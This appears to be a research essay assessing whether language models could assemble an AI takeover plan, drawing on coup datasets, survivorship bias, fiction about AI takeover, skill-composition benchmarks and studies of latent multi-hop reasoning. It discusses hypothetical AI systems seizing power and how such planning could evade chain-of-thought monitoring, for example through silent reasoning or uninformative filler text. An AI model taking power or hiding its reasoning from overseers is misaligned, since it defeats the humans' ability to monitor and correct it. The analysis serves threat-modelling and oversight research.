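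The totals depend heavily on what each project counts. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier lists and rejected nearly two-thirds of them. Many of the rejected cases were rebellions, popular protests or plots that nobody had tried to carry out, and in 171 cases they found no evidence that anything had happened. They also left out invasions and self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes extra powers, so a list of every seizure of power would be much longer.

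### How far a coup resembles a takeover

A coup has to last a week to count as a success, whereas a takeover is control that people cannot reverse. Few coups come close to that. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that coups tend to lead to more coups. In Mali, officers removed the president in August 2020, and nine months later their leader removed the interim president. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes several hours of fighting in the capital during the August 2026 attempt against General Tchiani, who has ruled Niger since 2023. Some coups change very little even while they last. The Colpus dataset separates coups that alter the ruling coalition from those that only replace the leader.

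A coup also captures a government that already exists. A state has a chief executive, a chain of command and officials who may keep working for whoever holds the office. The world as a whole has no such office. Someone who wanted global power would have to hold many states at once while the others reacted, and there is no record of anyone doing this. The task is more than an untried combination of familiar skills. An AI system that took over a single country would have far more precedents, although none of them involved an AI.

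Even the national cases are few compared with the many millions of examples of lying that Dearnaley mentions, but a lot has been written about them. The *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État*, a companion to Colpus, covers 582 attempts in 108 countries in more than 1,400 entries, according to Library Journal. Newspapers describe the same events repeatedly, often in the same words. When soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025, Chin wrote an article about it for The Conversation Africa. The Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle also ran the article, under the title *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* (2025), and the magazine Africa Defense Forum quoted it at length in *Malagasy Upheaval Shows Coup Problem Is Continental* (2025).

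If variety matters more than volume for text, as it did for the image generators, a model would learn much less from a thousand articles about one coup than from a thousand articles each about a different coup.

### What the different kinds of writing contain

A planner might use research on coups and other literatures. These differ in how much description, explanation, practical advice and measurement they contain, and in what they assume about the reader's situation.

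| Kind of writing | What it mostly contains | What it usually takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political science of coups | Counts, and explanations of where coups are common | Plotters who already belong to the state |
| Military history | Detailed descriptions of campaigns, with explanations | Governments and armies that already exist |
| Military doctrine | Rules of thumb, and figures for supply and movement | Soldiers who obey orders |
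| Business strategy | Company case studies and rules of thumb | Courts that enforce contracts |
| Negotiation research | Explanations and measured effects, often from experiments | Parties who mostly keep their bargains |
| Memoirs | First-hand description and the author's stated reasons | The author's good faith |

Explanations of coups mostly concern where one is likely. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) sorts the causes of recent African coups and coup attempts into structural root factors, political dynamics in the preceding period and immediate triggers. Chin and Kirkpatrick find that the African countries with recent coups are disproportionately poor and have often had coups before. These findings help an aid agency decide which countries to worry about, but they are of very little use for predicting what a particular minister will do on a particular day.

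Some of the writing gives advice on carrying out a seizure of power or responding to one. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote its report as a playbook for American officials responding to a coup. One of its rules is to act early, when democracy is starting to erode, because outside influence is strongest then. Two of the 14 sources that Powell and Thyne drew on are books titled as practical guides to coups, but neither was written for a computer program. One defines a coup as the work of part of the state apparatus, and the other as the work of soldiers, politicians or mercenaries.

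The assumptions in the last column of the table matter most when a planner combines advice from several fields. In the library case, the timetable works only if railway staff follow it, and the conditional promises work only if ministries honour them. The librarian can count on both because the country's institutions are working normally. Someone trying to seize power would be disrupting those institutions, so sound advice from a business book could fail for reasons the book never mentions. A model would have to notice which pieces of its knowledge were no longer true, as well as fit them together.

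### Failures that leave no record

Surviving accounts cover successful coups more completely than failed coups or plots. In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) compared the standard datasets with regional scholarship, archives and memoirs on Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Western sources always covered the successful coups. They were more likely to miss failed ones, although the authors judged the existing data on these largely adequate. Plots and rumours were the most likely to be missing, and often appeared only in the work of regional specialists.

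Powell and Thyne looked for this kind of bias in 2011. They checked whether the alleged coups they could not verify came mostly from particular regions or periods, and found no significant pattern. Ben Hammou and colleagues, including Powell, point out that this check is seriously flawed because the earlier lists and the new one would all miss the same events if they relied on similar news sources.

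Leaving out plots that never reached an attempt can make coups look much more successful. In the Cline Center's data, 54% of attempted coups succeeded. Counting the 281 conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 41%, and including unrecorded conspiracies would lower it further. But governments invented some of the recorded plots to justify repression, which is one reason Powell and Thyne left plots out. Chin (2020), in *When Are Coups Fake News?*, reports that Colpus excludes 27 events because of credible concerns that they were staged. So a learner cannot correct the record just by assuming more failures than it shows.

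A learner could also draw the wrong lesson about what works. Suppose many libraries have faced floods, and those that saved their books later published histories of the rescue. A library that lost its books may also have lost the record of its plan. If half of the published histories describe a director who waited until the last possible day before pressing the transport ministry, waiting will look like a reasonable tactic, even though it may have ruined most of the libraries that tried it.

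Failed attempts to seize power can leave plenty of text if they reach the news. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) has about 130 pages on failed coups and three on successful ones, and includes some failures that are missing from Powell and Thyne's list of coups. The worst gap in the written record is in plans that people abandoned or that the authorities stopped early, because those cases would show most clearly how a promising plan goes wrong before it starts.

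### Causes that people find afterwards

Historians usually know how a story ended before they explain it. In March 2021, soldiers attacked the presidential palace in Niger two days before a new president's inauguration and fled after half an hour. The alleged leader and the attackers made no public statements. Chin and Kirkpatrick infer a motive from the timing and the incoming president's ethnic background, and they warn that their article is a first history, not the final one. Later writers may be less careful, and a reasonable guess can become the accepted cause if enough people repeat it.

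Frameworks like UNDP's are also easier to apply after a coup than before one. Most countries have some structural weakness and some recent political quarrel, and almost any event in the week before a coup can be called the trigger. To find out whether a condition matters, researchers have to include countries that had it but no coup, as statistical studies do. Chin and colleagues, for example, found that poverty predicts coups that change the ruling coalition but not coups that only replace the leader. But such results are averages over many countries and years.

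Hindsight is a particular problem for a language model because the model is trained to predict what historians write. If historians regularly write that a government fell because it was corrupt, the model will learn to predict that explanation whether or not corruption decided the outcome. It may then predict that corrupt governments will fall, even though many last for decades.

The training text also contains a partial remedy. Newspapers from the week before a coup record what people expected at the time, and a model that connected them with later histories could learn how surprising the outcome was. But as with Brahe's journal, a model might predict text well without learning this, because it can predict most historians quite well by repeating their explanations.

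### What nobody wrote down

Little may become public about a coup attempt even when the authorities catch the people involved. After the attempt in Niger in March 2021, they arrested the alleged leader, an air force captain, within a month. The army quietly dismissed him and five other officers a year later. Chin and Kirkpatrick know of no public trial, and they could not establish why he acted or who conspired with him.

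Archives and memoirs fill some of these gaps, which is why Ben Hammou and colleagues want researchers to use them more. But archives may stay closed for decades, people who write memoirs have reputations to protect, and some knowledge is never written down.

People have the strongest reasons to hide the details that mattered most, so the omissions are not random. A learner that sees only the public events may infer that they were enough to produce the result. In the library case, the official history might reproduce the ministries' conditional promises in full but omit a private telephone call that persuaded the transport minister to sign. If a model copied the promises, its plan would look complete, and nothing in the history would indicate that anything was missing.

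Accurate lessons can also go out of date. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* describes how officers in Iraq copied Egypt's coup six years later, and how others followed in Yemen, Libya and Sudan. Governments were watching too, and Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered similar conspiracies, partly because some rulers had prepared and had foreign help. Imitation may matter less now, since Chin and Kirkpatrick found relatively little evidence that recent African coups directly caused one another. But a model that treats 75 years of coups alike will mix lessons that still hold with lessons that defenders learned long ago.

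### Human usurpers and AI systems

Nearly everyone in these records started with advantages that an AI system lacks. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them, senior officers were the largest group, and civilians led only a few. So the typical coup leader already commanded people who were used to obeying, and also had a legal position, a body, and colleagues who had known them for years.

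The historical record contains no advice on planning a coup under the conditions an AI system faces, because no general has ever had to do so. An AI system has no rank and cannot legally hold office. It runs on computers that other people own and can switch off. Its owners may be able to read everything it writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. They can also run the same model thousands of times in invented situations to see what it would do.

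The system could run many copies of itself, which might predict one another more easily than human conspirators do. This would make some of the history of conspiracies less relevant, because much of it concerns people who lost their nerve or betrayed their friends. But the copies would also share weaknesses, and an owner who discovered what one copy was doing would learn a lot about the rest.

The historical record should be a better guide to how officials, soldiers and citizens would respond to an AI taking power than to how the AI would act, because they would still be human and history contains a great deal about how people decide whether to accept a new authority. They might react differently to a machine, however, and no past case shows how. The record would fit more closely if the AI worked through a person who already had rank and followers, but that person might end up with the power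 instead.

### Stories and analysis about AI takeover

Human writing describes AI systems taking power, but every description is fictional or hypothetical. Novelists have written about the subject for generations, and researchers and forecasters have published scenarios and technical papers on it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a list of blocked terms to find documents about AI in a large collection of training text. The list flagged 9.3% of the collection, which gives a rough idea of how much text there is about AI of any kind. The share about takeover is far smaller, because the list was meant to catch any general discussion of AI, as well as hostile portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

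Such writing can affect how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch and asked them to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers wanted. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%. Adding a similar amount about well-behaved systems instead lowered it to 9%. On questions that matched none of the added material, only the documents about good behaviour had an effect, which was still large.

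These results are about propensity. A model could choose an option that involved deceiving its evaluators without knowing how to deceive them, and the researchers deliberately wrote questions that did not require advanced capabilities. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that reading about AI takeover helps a model plan a takeover.

How much a text could help depends on how fully it explains how to get from one step to the next. Many stories describe an outcome but no workable way to reach it. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Tice and colleagues used as a source of test questions, includes a system called Agent-4 that has to build its own successor. To do this safely, "it needs to solve its own alignment problem", which means making the successor share its aims. The sentence identifies a step that is still an unsolved research problem. It is about as useful as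 a history of the library's rescue that says only that the ministries reached an agreement in time.

A novel may contain more detail, but its plan works because the author decided that the guards would not notice, and nobody has tested it against real guards. Researchers who worry about takeover also have good reason not to publish anything that would work.

Such descriptions could still help a model divide up the problem, which was the hard part of the library case. Writing about AI takeover suggests many ways to divide it and covers topics that no history of coups does, such as copying, monitoring and dependence on other people's computers. A model that had read it would not have to discover for itself that these things matter. But none of the suggested divisions comes with a record of how it worked out, so the model would have to choose among them by how convincing they sounded.

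## Whether models produce combinations they have never seen

Most combinations of skills must be missing from any training text, because there are too many of them. Ten thousand skills form more than 400 trillion different sets of four, thousands of times the number of sentences in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. A model that usually succeeds with random sets of four must therefore succeed with many that it has never seen.

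### Why better prediction might bring new combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) builds a mathematical theory around this count. It treats text as if someone drew *k* skills at random from a long list and then wrote a passage that readers can understand only by using all of them. One example is a well-known sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". A reader has to handle pronouns and causes, and know something about councils and protests, to see that "they" means the councillors.

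The theory needs a link between understanding a passage and predicting its words. Arora and Goyal assume that multiple-choice questions can test understanding, and that a model's mistakes on them closely follow its *excess loss*, the part of its prediction error that a perfect predictor of human writing would avoid. They also rely on measurements from many models showing that excess loss falls by about half when the network and its training text both grow tenfold.

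Suppose a model misunderstands a tenth of all passages. We can't tell from that average alone how often it fails on passages that use a particular skill, because the failures might be concentrated on a few skills. But each passage draws its skills at random, so a tenth of the passages cannot include most of the passages for many skills at once. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to turn this into a guarantee, which might be that at least 80% of skills have failures in no more than 16% of their passages.

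Joining passages two at a time extends the guarantee to pairs of skills. A double passage counts as a failure if the model misunderstands either half, so failures are up to twice as common. If the model's loss halves, it fails on double passages no more often than it did on single ones before, and the guarantee for single skills holds for pairs. Halving the loss requires a tenfold scale-up. By this reasoning, each tenfold scale-up doubles the number of skills that a model can combine about as well as before, from one to two, then to four. Since the possible sets of skills far outnumber the training passages, a model that is competent on even a tenth of those sets must have learned some that it never saw.

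This proof is of limited help in judging whether models can assemble plans. Arora and Goyal add no new questions when they join two passages, so a model can count as combining two skills that it used in unrelated passages. They acknowledge that they do not define combining skills and that their measure of competence does not cover a change in the kind of text. In a plan for taking power, strategy, logistics and negotiation would have to affect one another, and the plan would be unlike the training text.

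The assumption of a random draw is also doubtful. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* points out that complex skills often build on basic ones and that certain skills frequently occur together. If railways usually appear with timetables and hardly ever with flood rescue, a model can predict text about railways very well and still be bad at the rare combination.

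*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) proposes a rival theory in which advanced skills can build on basic ones, and the ability to combine skills appears abruptly once enough of them are connected. That would make forecasting harder than if the ability grew gradually, because a model's failure to combine five skills would be weaker evidence that a slightly larger model would also fail.

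### Skill-Mix

In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether models can produce new combinations of skills. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, simple logical deduction and the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question), and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. For each trial they drew *k* skills and one topic at random, and asked a model to write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that used every skill. Some of the researchers tried the task with four skills and averaged more than seven minutes per question.

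GPT-4 graded the texts, including its own, giving one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. Each model had three attempts at a combination, and only the best counted. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 52% of those with four and 29% of those with six.

The number of ways to choose five skills from 101 is

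(101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 79,208,745.

With 100 topics, this makes about 7.9 billion tasks. But RedPajama may contain as many as 50 billion sentences, so the number of tasks alone doesn't show that the combinations GPT-4 produced were new. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many of the combinations would appear in a training text by chance.

They wrote *p_s* for the share of sentences that use an average skill on the list, *p_t* for the share that concern an average topic, and *L* for the number of sentences in the training text. If skills and topics occur independently, the text contains about *p_s^k* × *p_t* × *L* examples of each combination. The model's rate of full marks is *α_k*. Yu and colleagues count a model as going beyond its training text if

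*α_k* > (3/2) × *p_s^k* × *p_t* × *L*.

When this holds, the model gets more than 1.5 times as many combinations right as the training text contains, so more than a third of the combinations it gets right must be absent from that text.

To make the test stricter, the researchers removed 17 skills that are common in ordinary text and gave no credit for a skill the model only named. They then estimated from RedPajama that *p_s* was at most 0.0144, *p_t* at most 0.0022 and *L* at most 5 × 10¹⁰. The last column of the table follows from these estimates.

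| Skills combined | Success rate needed | GPT-4's success rate | Smallest share of successes that were new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | about 0.10 | about 0.12 | about 43% |
| 6 | about 0.0015 | about 0.08 | about 99% |

With five skills, GPT-4 passes only narrowly. It would fail if its training text contained 20% more of these combinations than estimated, which could easily be true. GPT-4's actual training text was secret and may have been larger than RedPajama. The skills may also occur together more often than they would by chance, since Yu and colleagues only checked whether pairs of skills were independent.

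The result for six skills is much safer, because the training text would have to contain more than 50 times as many combinations as estimated to overturn it. But it depends on very few successes. If the researchers filtered their original 100 combinations, about 32 would have contained no common skill, and an 8% success rate on those is two or three successes. They had also dropped some skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony, so the scores cover only skills that combine fairly well.

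No other model in the test met the condition. The results for Meta's Llama 2 models fit the doubling rule only loosely. Scores collapsed at two skills for the model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and at three skills for the model with 70 billion. The rule might suggest four for the larger model, but it assumes that the training text grows too, and these models were all trained on the same text.

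GPT-4 is several generations old, and there appear to be no published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) used the test, but on a small Llama model. *SkillNet* (2026) evaluated newer systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found them weak at composing skills from large public libraries. But its "skills" are packages of instructions that a model can load, so a model might fail because it picks the wrong package, even if it would have combined the right ones well.

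Even so, if GPT-4 could write new combinations of six skills in 2023, then at least one model was not limited to the combinations in its training text, and the simplest form of the distance objection is false.

### Practice at combining

A model that combines skills badly may still learn to do it better from examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) gave two small models further training on nearly 14,000 short passages that GPT-4 had written using one, two or three skills each. The passages with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested whether the models could combine other kinds of skills, such as logic and reasoning about other people's minds, which they had practised only one at a time.

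Training raised Llama 2 13B's success rate at combining three held-out skills from 4% to 37%. The rate rose from 1% to 9% with four skills, more than any training passage had contained, and from zero to 2% with five. When the test drew from all the skills, so that one set could mix rhetoric with logic, the trained model reached 15% with four skills and 6% with five.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a "meta-skill" of combining, which they could apply to other skills. A control experiment supports this by showing that the gain in combining came mostly from practice at combining. When the same model was trained only on passages that each used a single skill, it became much better at using skills singly but still managed only 5% of the held-out sets of three.

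This is good evidence that general knowledge can be enough. A model would not need examples of logistics combined with negotiation if it had practised combining other things. The same experiments suggest that models learn to combine skills better from some kinds of text than from others. Llama 2 learned more from 8,000 passages, about 2,000 of which used three skills, than from 10,000 passages that used only one or two. A model might also learn more from a history that covers supply, alliances and bargaining in the same chapter than from three separate manuals.

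But combining skills remained difficult. After training, Llama 2 used a single held-out skill correctly 96% of the time and five together only 2% of the time. If combining skills added no difficulty, it would have succeeded with five about 82% of the time (0.96⁵). Some of the gap may come from having to fit everything into four sentences.

### When one skill acts on the result of another

In Skill-Mix, a model can add a metaphor to a text without changing the logical deduction in it. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, compared tasks with separate parts like these to tasks in which one operation applies to the result of another. They showed models examples of two simple tasks, then gave them a problem that required both.

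Llama 2 70B was right 97% of the time when it had to add one to a number and capitalize a word, which it could handle separately. It was perfect at capitalizing words and at swapping two words when it did each alone, but only 37% accurate when it had to do both to the same pair. None of the nine models ever succeeded at both replacing two words with their opposites and swapping them, although each could find the opposites more than half the time. Larger models were generally better at the separable tasks, but size gave no consistent benefit when one step depended on another.

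Models often succeeded at the combined task once they were given a few examples of it. Such examples raised Llama 2 70B's score from 37% to 100% on a task that combined capitalizing and swapping, so the model could already do both operations but had not combined them reliably. A model planning a takeover would lack examples of the combined task.

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 openly available models examples of simple tasks and of the combined task, and varied the number of each. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks often made the models worse at combining them. For instance, the average accuracy of one Llama model fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

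The models often matched a problem to examples that shared one of its symbols, and then carried out only the task in those examples. When a problem required both finding opposites and making a swap, models that had seen many examples of finding opposites were more likely to give the opposites without the swap. Examples with written-out reasoning did not reliably help, because a model could still apply a skill at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a combined task with some steps missing, which showed where the skill belonged.

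These experiments are only weak evidence about today's leading models, because they tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters and required them to learn the meaning of arbitrary symbols from the prompt rather than use skills learned in training. But *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found a related weakness in skills that were learned in training. Models trained on formal problems improved only modestly on the same kind of problem in everyday language. Apparently, a model can have a skill without recognizing that a situation calls for it.

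A planner could make the same mistake. If a model was trained on far more text about railway timetables than about bargaining, it might treat the library's problem as a scheduling exercise. It would then find the best use of two trains a day, but its plan would not include asking the transport ministry for four.

### Multiplication and longer chains

The steps of long multiplication depend more on each other, since a wrong digit in one column can spoil the next. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on it, along with logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew longer. The researchers also trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger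 ones, even when the training examples included every step.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen. The calculations behind correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those behind wrong answers. In one test with numbers of a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. The model had probably remembered many of these answers.

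Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *ε*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred steps all succeed about 37% of the time. When each step uses the previous result, the calculation must also include *c*, the chance of recovering from an earlier mistake. Over a very long chain, accuracy cannot exceed *c*/(*c* + *ε*). They expected *c* to be tiny because they had in mind recoveries that happen by luck, but a model that checks its work can also find and correct its mistakes. With a 1% error rate and a 9% chance of recovering at each step, the limit would be 90%.

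Later models became much better at multiplication. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while its successor o1, which reasons at length before answering, struggled mainly with numbers longer than nine digits. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right. A year earlier, no model had passed the hardest one, which had nine digits. But the test's expected answer to that problem was wrong at the time, so part of the apparent progress may come from correcting it.

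Models still depend heavily on writing out the steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most can do more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but five-digit ones are too hard even for leading models. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes small networks that stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit numbers after ordinary training because they never learned to store intermediate results. Researchers on the same project found that a network could learn to store them if its training began with written steps and gradually removed them. Two-hop questions pose the same problem with facts instead of arithmetic, because a model has to find one fact before it can look up another.

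The failures that Dziri and colleagues found were therefore not permanent limits of language models. But developers can generate as many multiplication problems as they want and check every answer, so progress on multiplication does not answer the feedback objection.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that models are still unreliable at combining familiar skills to solve unfamiliar problems, even though they can now do some tasks better than any person. In their system, the harness does part of the work. It keeps a long problem in a file, and the model writes small programs that pass pieces of the problem to other copies of itself. Each copy then gets something familiar even when the whole problem is new. After training only on short tasks, the system generalized to tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Training on matching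 documents by writing style also helped it match mathematics problems.

This is strong evidence that a model can reuse a way of dividing up work. But in some of these tasks the pieces are almost independent, as when many copies of a model each label a few records from a long list. No record's label affects another's, so the harness only has to collect the results.

### Parts that limit one another

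A version of Skill-Mix could have a model write a few sentences about the flooded library that use railway scheduling, conditional promises and the care of old books. The model might write that two trains a day will carry the collection, that each ministry will help if the others do, and that the rarest volumes will leave first. This answer would deserve full marks for using all three skills, even though the plan would leave 400,000 volumes in the library when the flood arrived.

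Now suppose the defence ministry mentions that its depot can unload only three trains a day, so running four no longer helps. If the transport ministry agrees after *d* days, 2*d* + 3(8 − *d*) trains can leave in time. The library still needs twenty, so the ministry must agree by the fourth day instead of the sixth. Even if it agreed at once, the move would end on the seventh day instead of the fifth, so the packing crews would need paying for longer and the depot would need a later return date.

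One fact from one negotiation has changed the other two and the timetable. A model might understand railways, bargaining and packing and still leave the old deadline in the plan. Skill-Mix would not detect this error, because none of its skills has to change when another does. Adding skills to a plan also increases the number of pairs that could clash, from ten with five skills to fifteen with six.

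In a power-seeking plan, more of the clashes between steps would come from how people react. A promise that wins over one official may alarm another whose cooperation a later step requires, and the planner would then have to revise both steps. Skill-Mix provides almost no evidence about whether a model can do this. The word-swapping experiments are closer in structure to this kind of planning, but they used weak models and have only two steps. Multiplication has many steps that depend on each other, and newer models handle them well, but its rules never change and every result is either right or wrong.

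A more direct test would give a model a finished timetable, signed promises and a packing list, and only then mention the unloading limit. The score would depend on whether the model changed everything the limit affected and nothing else.

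## Whether models join separately learned facts without writing out the steps

Suppose a model learns from one training document that a library's depot is in the town of Eastholm, and from another that the railway to Eastholm closes on Sundays. "On which day can no train reach the depot?" is a *two-hop question*, because the model must identify the town before it can identify the day. Answering it with neither document in the prompt takes *out-of-context reasoning*, which means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training. If the model also answers immediately, without first writing that the depot is in Eastholm, it is using *latent reasoning*, which happens inside the network and leaves no written steps.

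Whether models must write out their steps affects how easily their owners can catch a dangerous plan early. If a model has to write something down whenever it combines two things it knows, assembling a plan that appears in no existing text will leave a readable trace that its owners can look for. Otherwise, it could work out part of the plan without leaving a trace. Models fail at multiplying long numbers without written steps, so there is some limit to what they can work out silently. Two-hop questions, whose answers depend on two linked facts, help to locate that limit for combining facts.

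### Two invented facts

Ordinary trivia questions are a poor test of whether a model can join facts. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" might say Yoko Ono without working out that the performer is John Lennon, because her name and the song appear together in many documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 of the chains, the training included two-hop questions, such as where a person's spouse was born, along with the answers, to show the models how to join the facts. The models were then tested on the other 243 chains, for which they had seen only the separate facts.

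The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order of the look-ups doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. A network runs its layers in order, so it can use the first fact to find the second only if the first is stored in an earlier layer. But if facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have scored around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into the lower layers of a Llama model and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. Extra training to make the model represent the spouse partway through the network didn't help either.

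Llama 3 8B did join facts silently under easier conditions. It answered some of the questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also answered about 20% silently when only one fact was invented. For example, it learned that a fictional Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala, and it had already learned from ordinary text who created Scala. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the ordinary ones, so it would have scored about 64% if joining them had added no difficulty. The 20% is still good evidence of latent reasoning, because no document links Nadia to Scala's creator.

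A planner would often face this mixed case, because it would have to combine new details about its situation with what it already knew about how the world works. Tests in which models completely fail to combine two invented facts may therefore make planning without writing out the steps look harder than it is.

### How far newer models have got

By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions in one test set without writing out the steps. GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9% on the same questions. The questions combined facts that models tend to know but that rarely appear together. One kind required adding 1900 to an element's atomic number and naming who won a Nobel Prize in that year. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models were not always better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% of the two-hop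 questions right and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Gemini's scores may be a little too high, because Google provides no way to switch off the model's reasoning and some of it could have gone unreported. Adding filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) after each question raised the two-hop score from 46% to 60% and the three-hop score from 18% to 34%. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they let the network do more computation before it answers. So extra text can help a model reason even when a monitor could learn nothing from reading it.

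Gemini combined facts much more easily when it could recall each one independently. It got 89% of questions right when it had to add two remembered numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. It got 36% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, because it could not recall the element until it had the sum. Xu, Shi and Liang found the same contrast with capital letters and swapped words. The type of fact also matters. In tests from 2025, the best models joined facts without writing out the steps 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

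Models passed the four-hop barrier in less than a year. In September 2026 Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, asking each question at least 20 times and checking that the models reported no written reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a certain airport is named after. Subramani then made the airport harder to identify, one step at a time.

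| How the question identified the airport | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| It serves the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was small and informal, and these examples are among those Subramani found most instructive. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Early indications were that, without writing out steps, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, while earlier models could solve ones that take people two or three minutes.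 Yet Astra failed some multi-hop questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. The ability to solve mathematics problems without written steps is therefore a poor guide to how many facts a model can chain together.

Models combine facts more accurately when the facts are in the prompt. Without writing out the steps, Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions that required two or three look-ups perfectly, and those that required four with more than 75% accuracy, when its prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated them along with the question. An AI system planning a real operation would have many details of its situation in the prompt, so tests of facts recalled from training probably understate its ability to combine them.

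### Why facts learned apart often stay apart

Leading developers keep their training data secret, so researchers studying why models fail to join facts without writing out the steps mostly train small networks of their own. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The training text gave only separate facts about one group of these people, but for the other group it also included examples that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend.

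Without any combined examples, the networks recalled about 97% of the single facts but answered only 1–2% of the two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried several ways of writing the combined examples. The best raised the score to 76% on new questions about the first group but left it at 1% for the second. Forgetting could explain some of that failure, because the extra examples also made the network worse at recalling single facts about the second group. But in one experiment, a network with a newer design recalled 99% of those facts and still answered only 1% of the two-hop questions.

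Training on two-hop examples did not teach the network to answer three-hop questions either, even about people in the first group. Training only on examples that named the friend did not help. The network had to see examples that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about someone without writing out the steps only if its training text already mentions that person in a context that combines facts.

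That conclusion seems too broad, because the fictional Nadia had never appeared in a combined context. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower explanation. The small network in that study could combine two facts even when the first had appeared in training only in isolation, provided that the second had served as the second step in some training question. It always failed when the second fact had appeared only in isolation.

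They traced the failure to what the different layers learn to do. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer, and the upper layers must use it to find the final one. But when a network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output. In the depot question, the lower layers would find Eastholm. If the model had learned about the Sunday closure only from sentences that begin with Eastholm, that fact would also be stored in the lower layers, and the computation would already have passed them by the time the model needed it.

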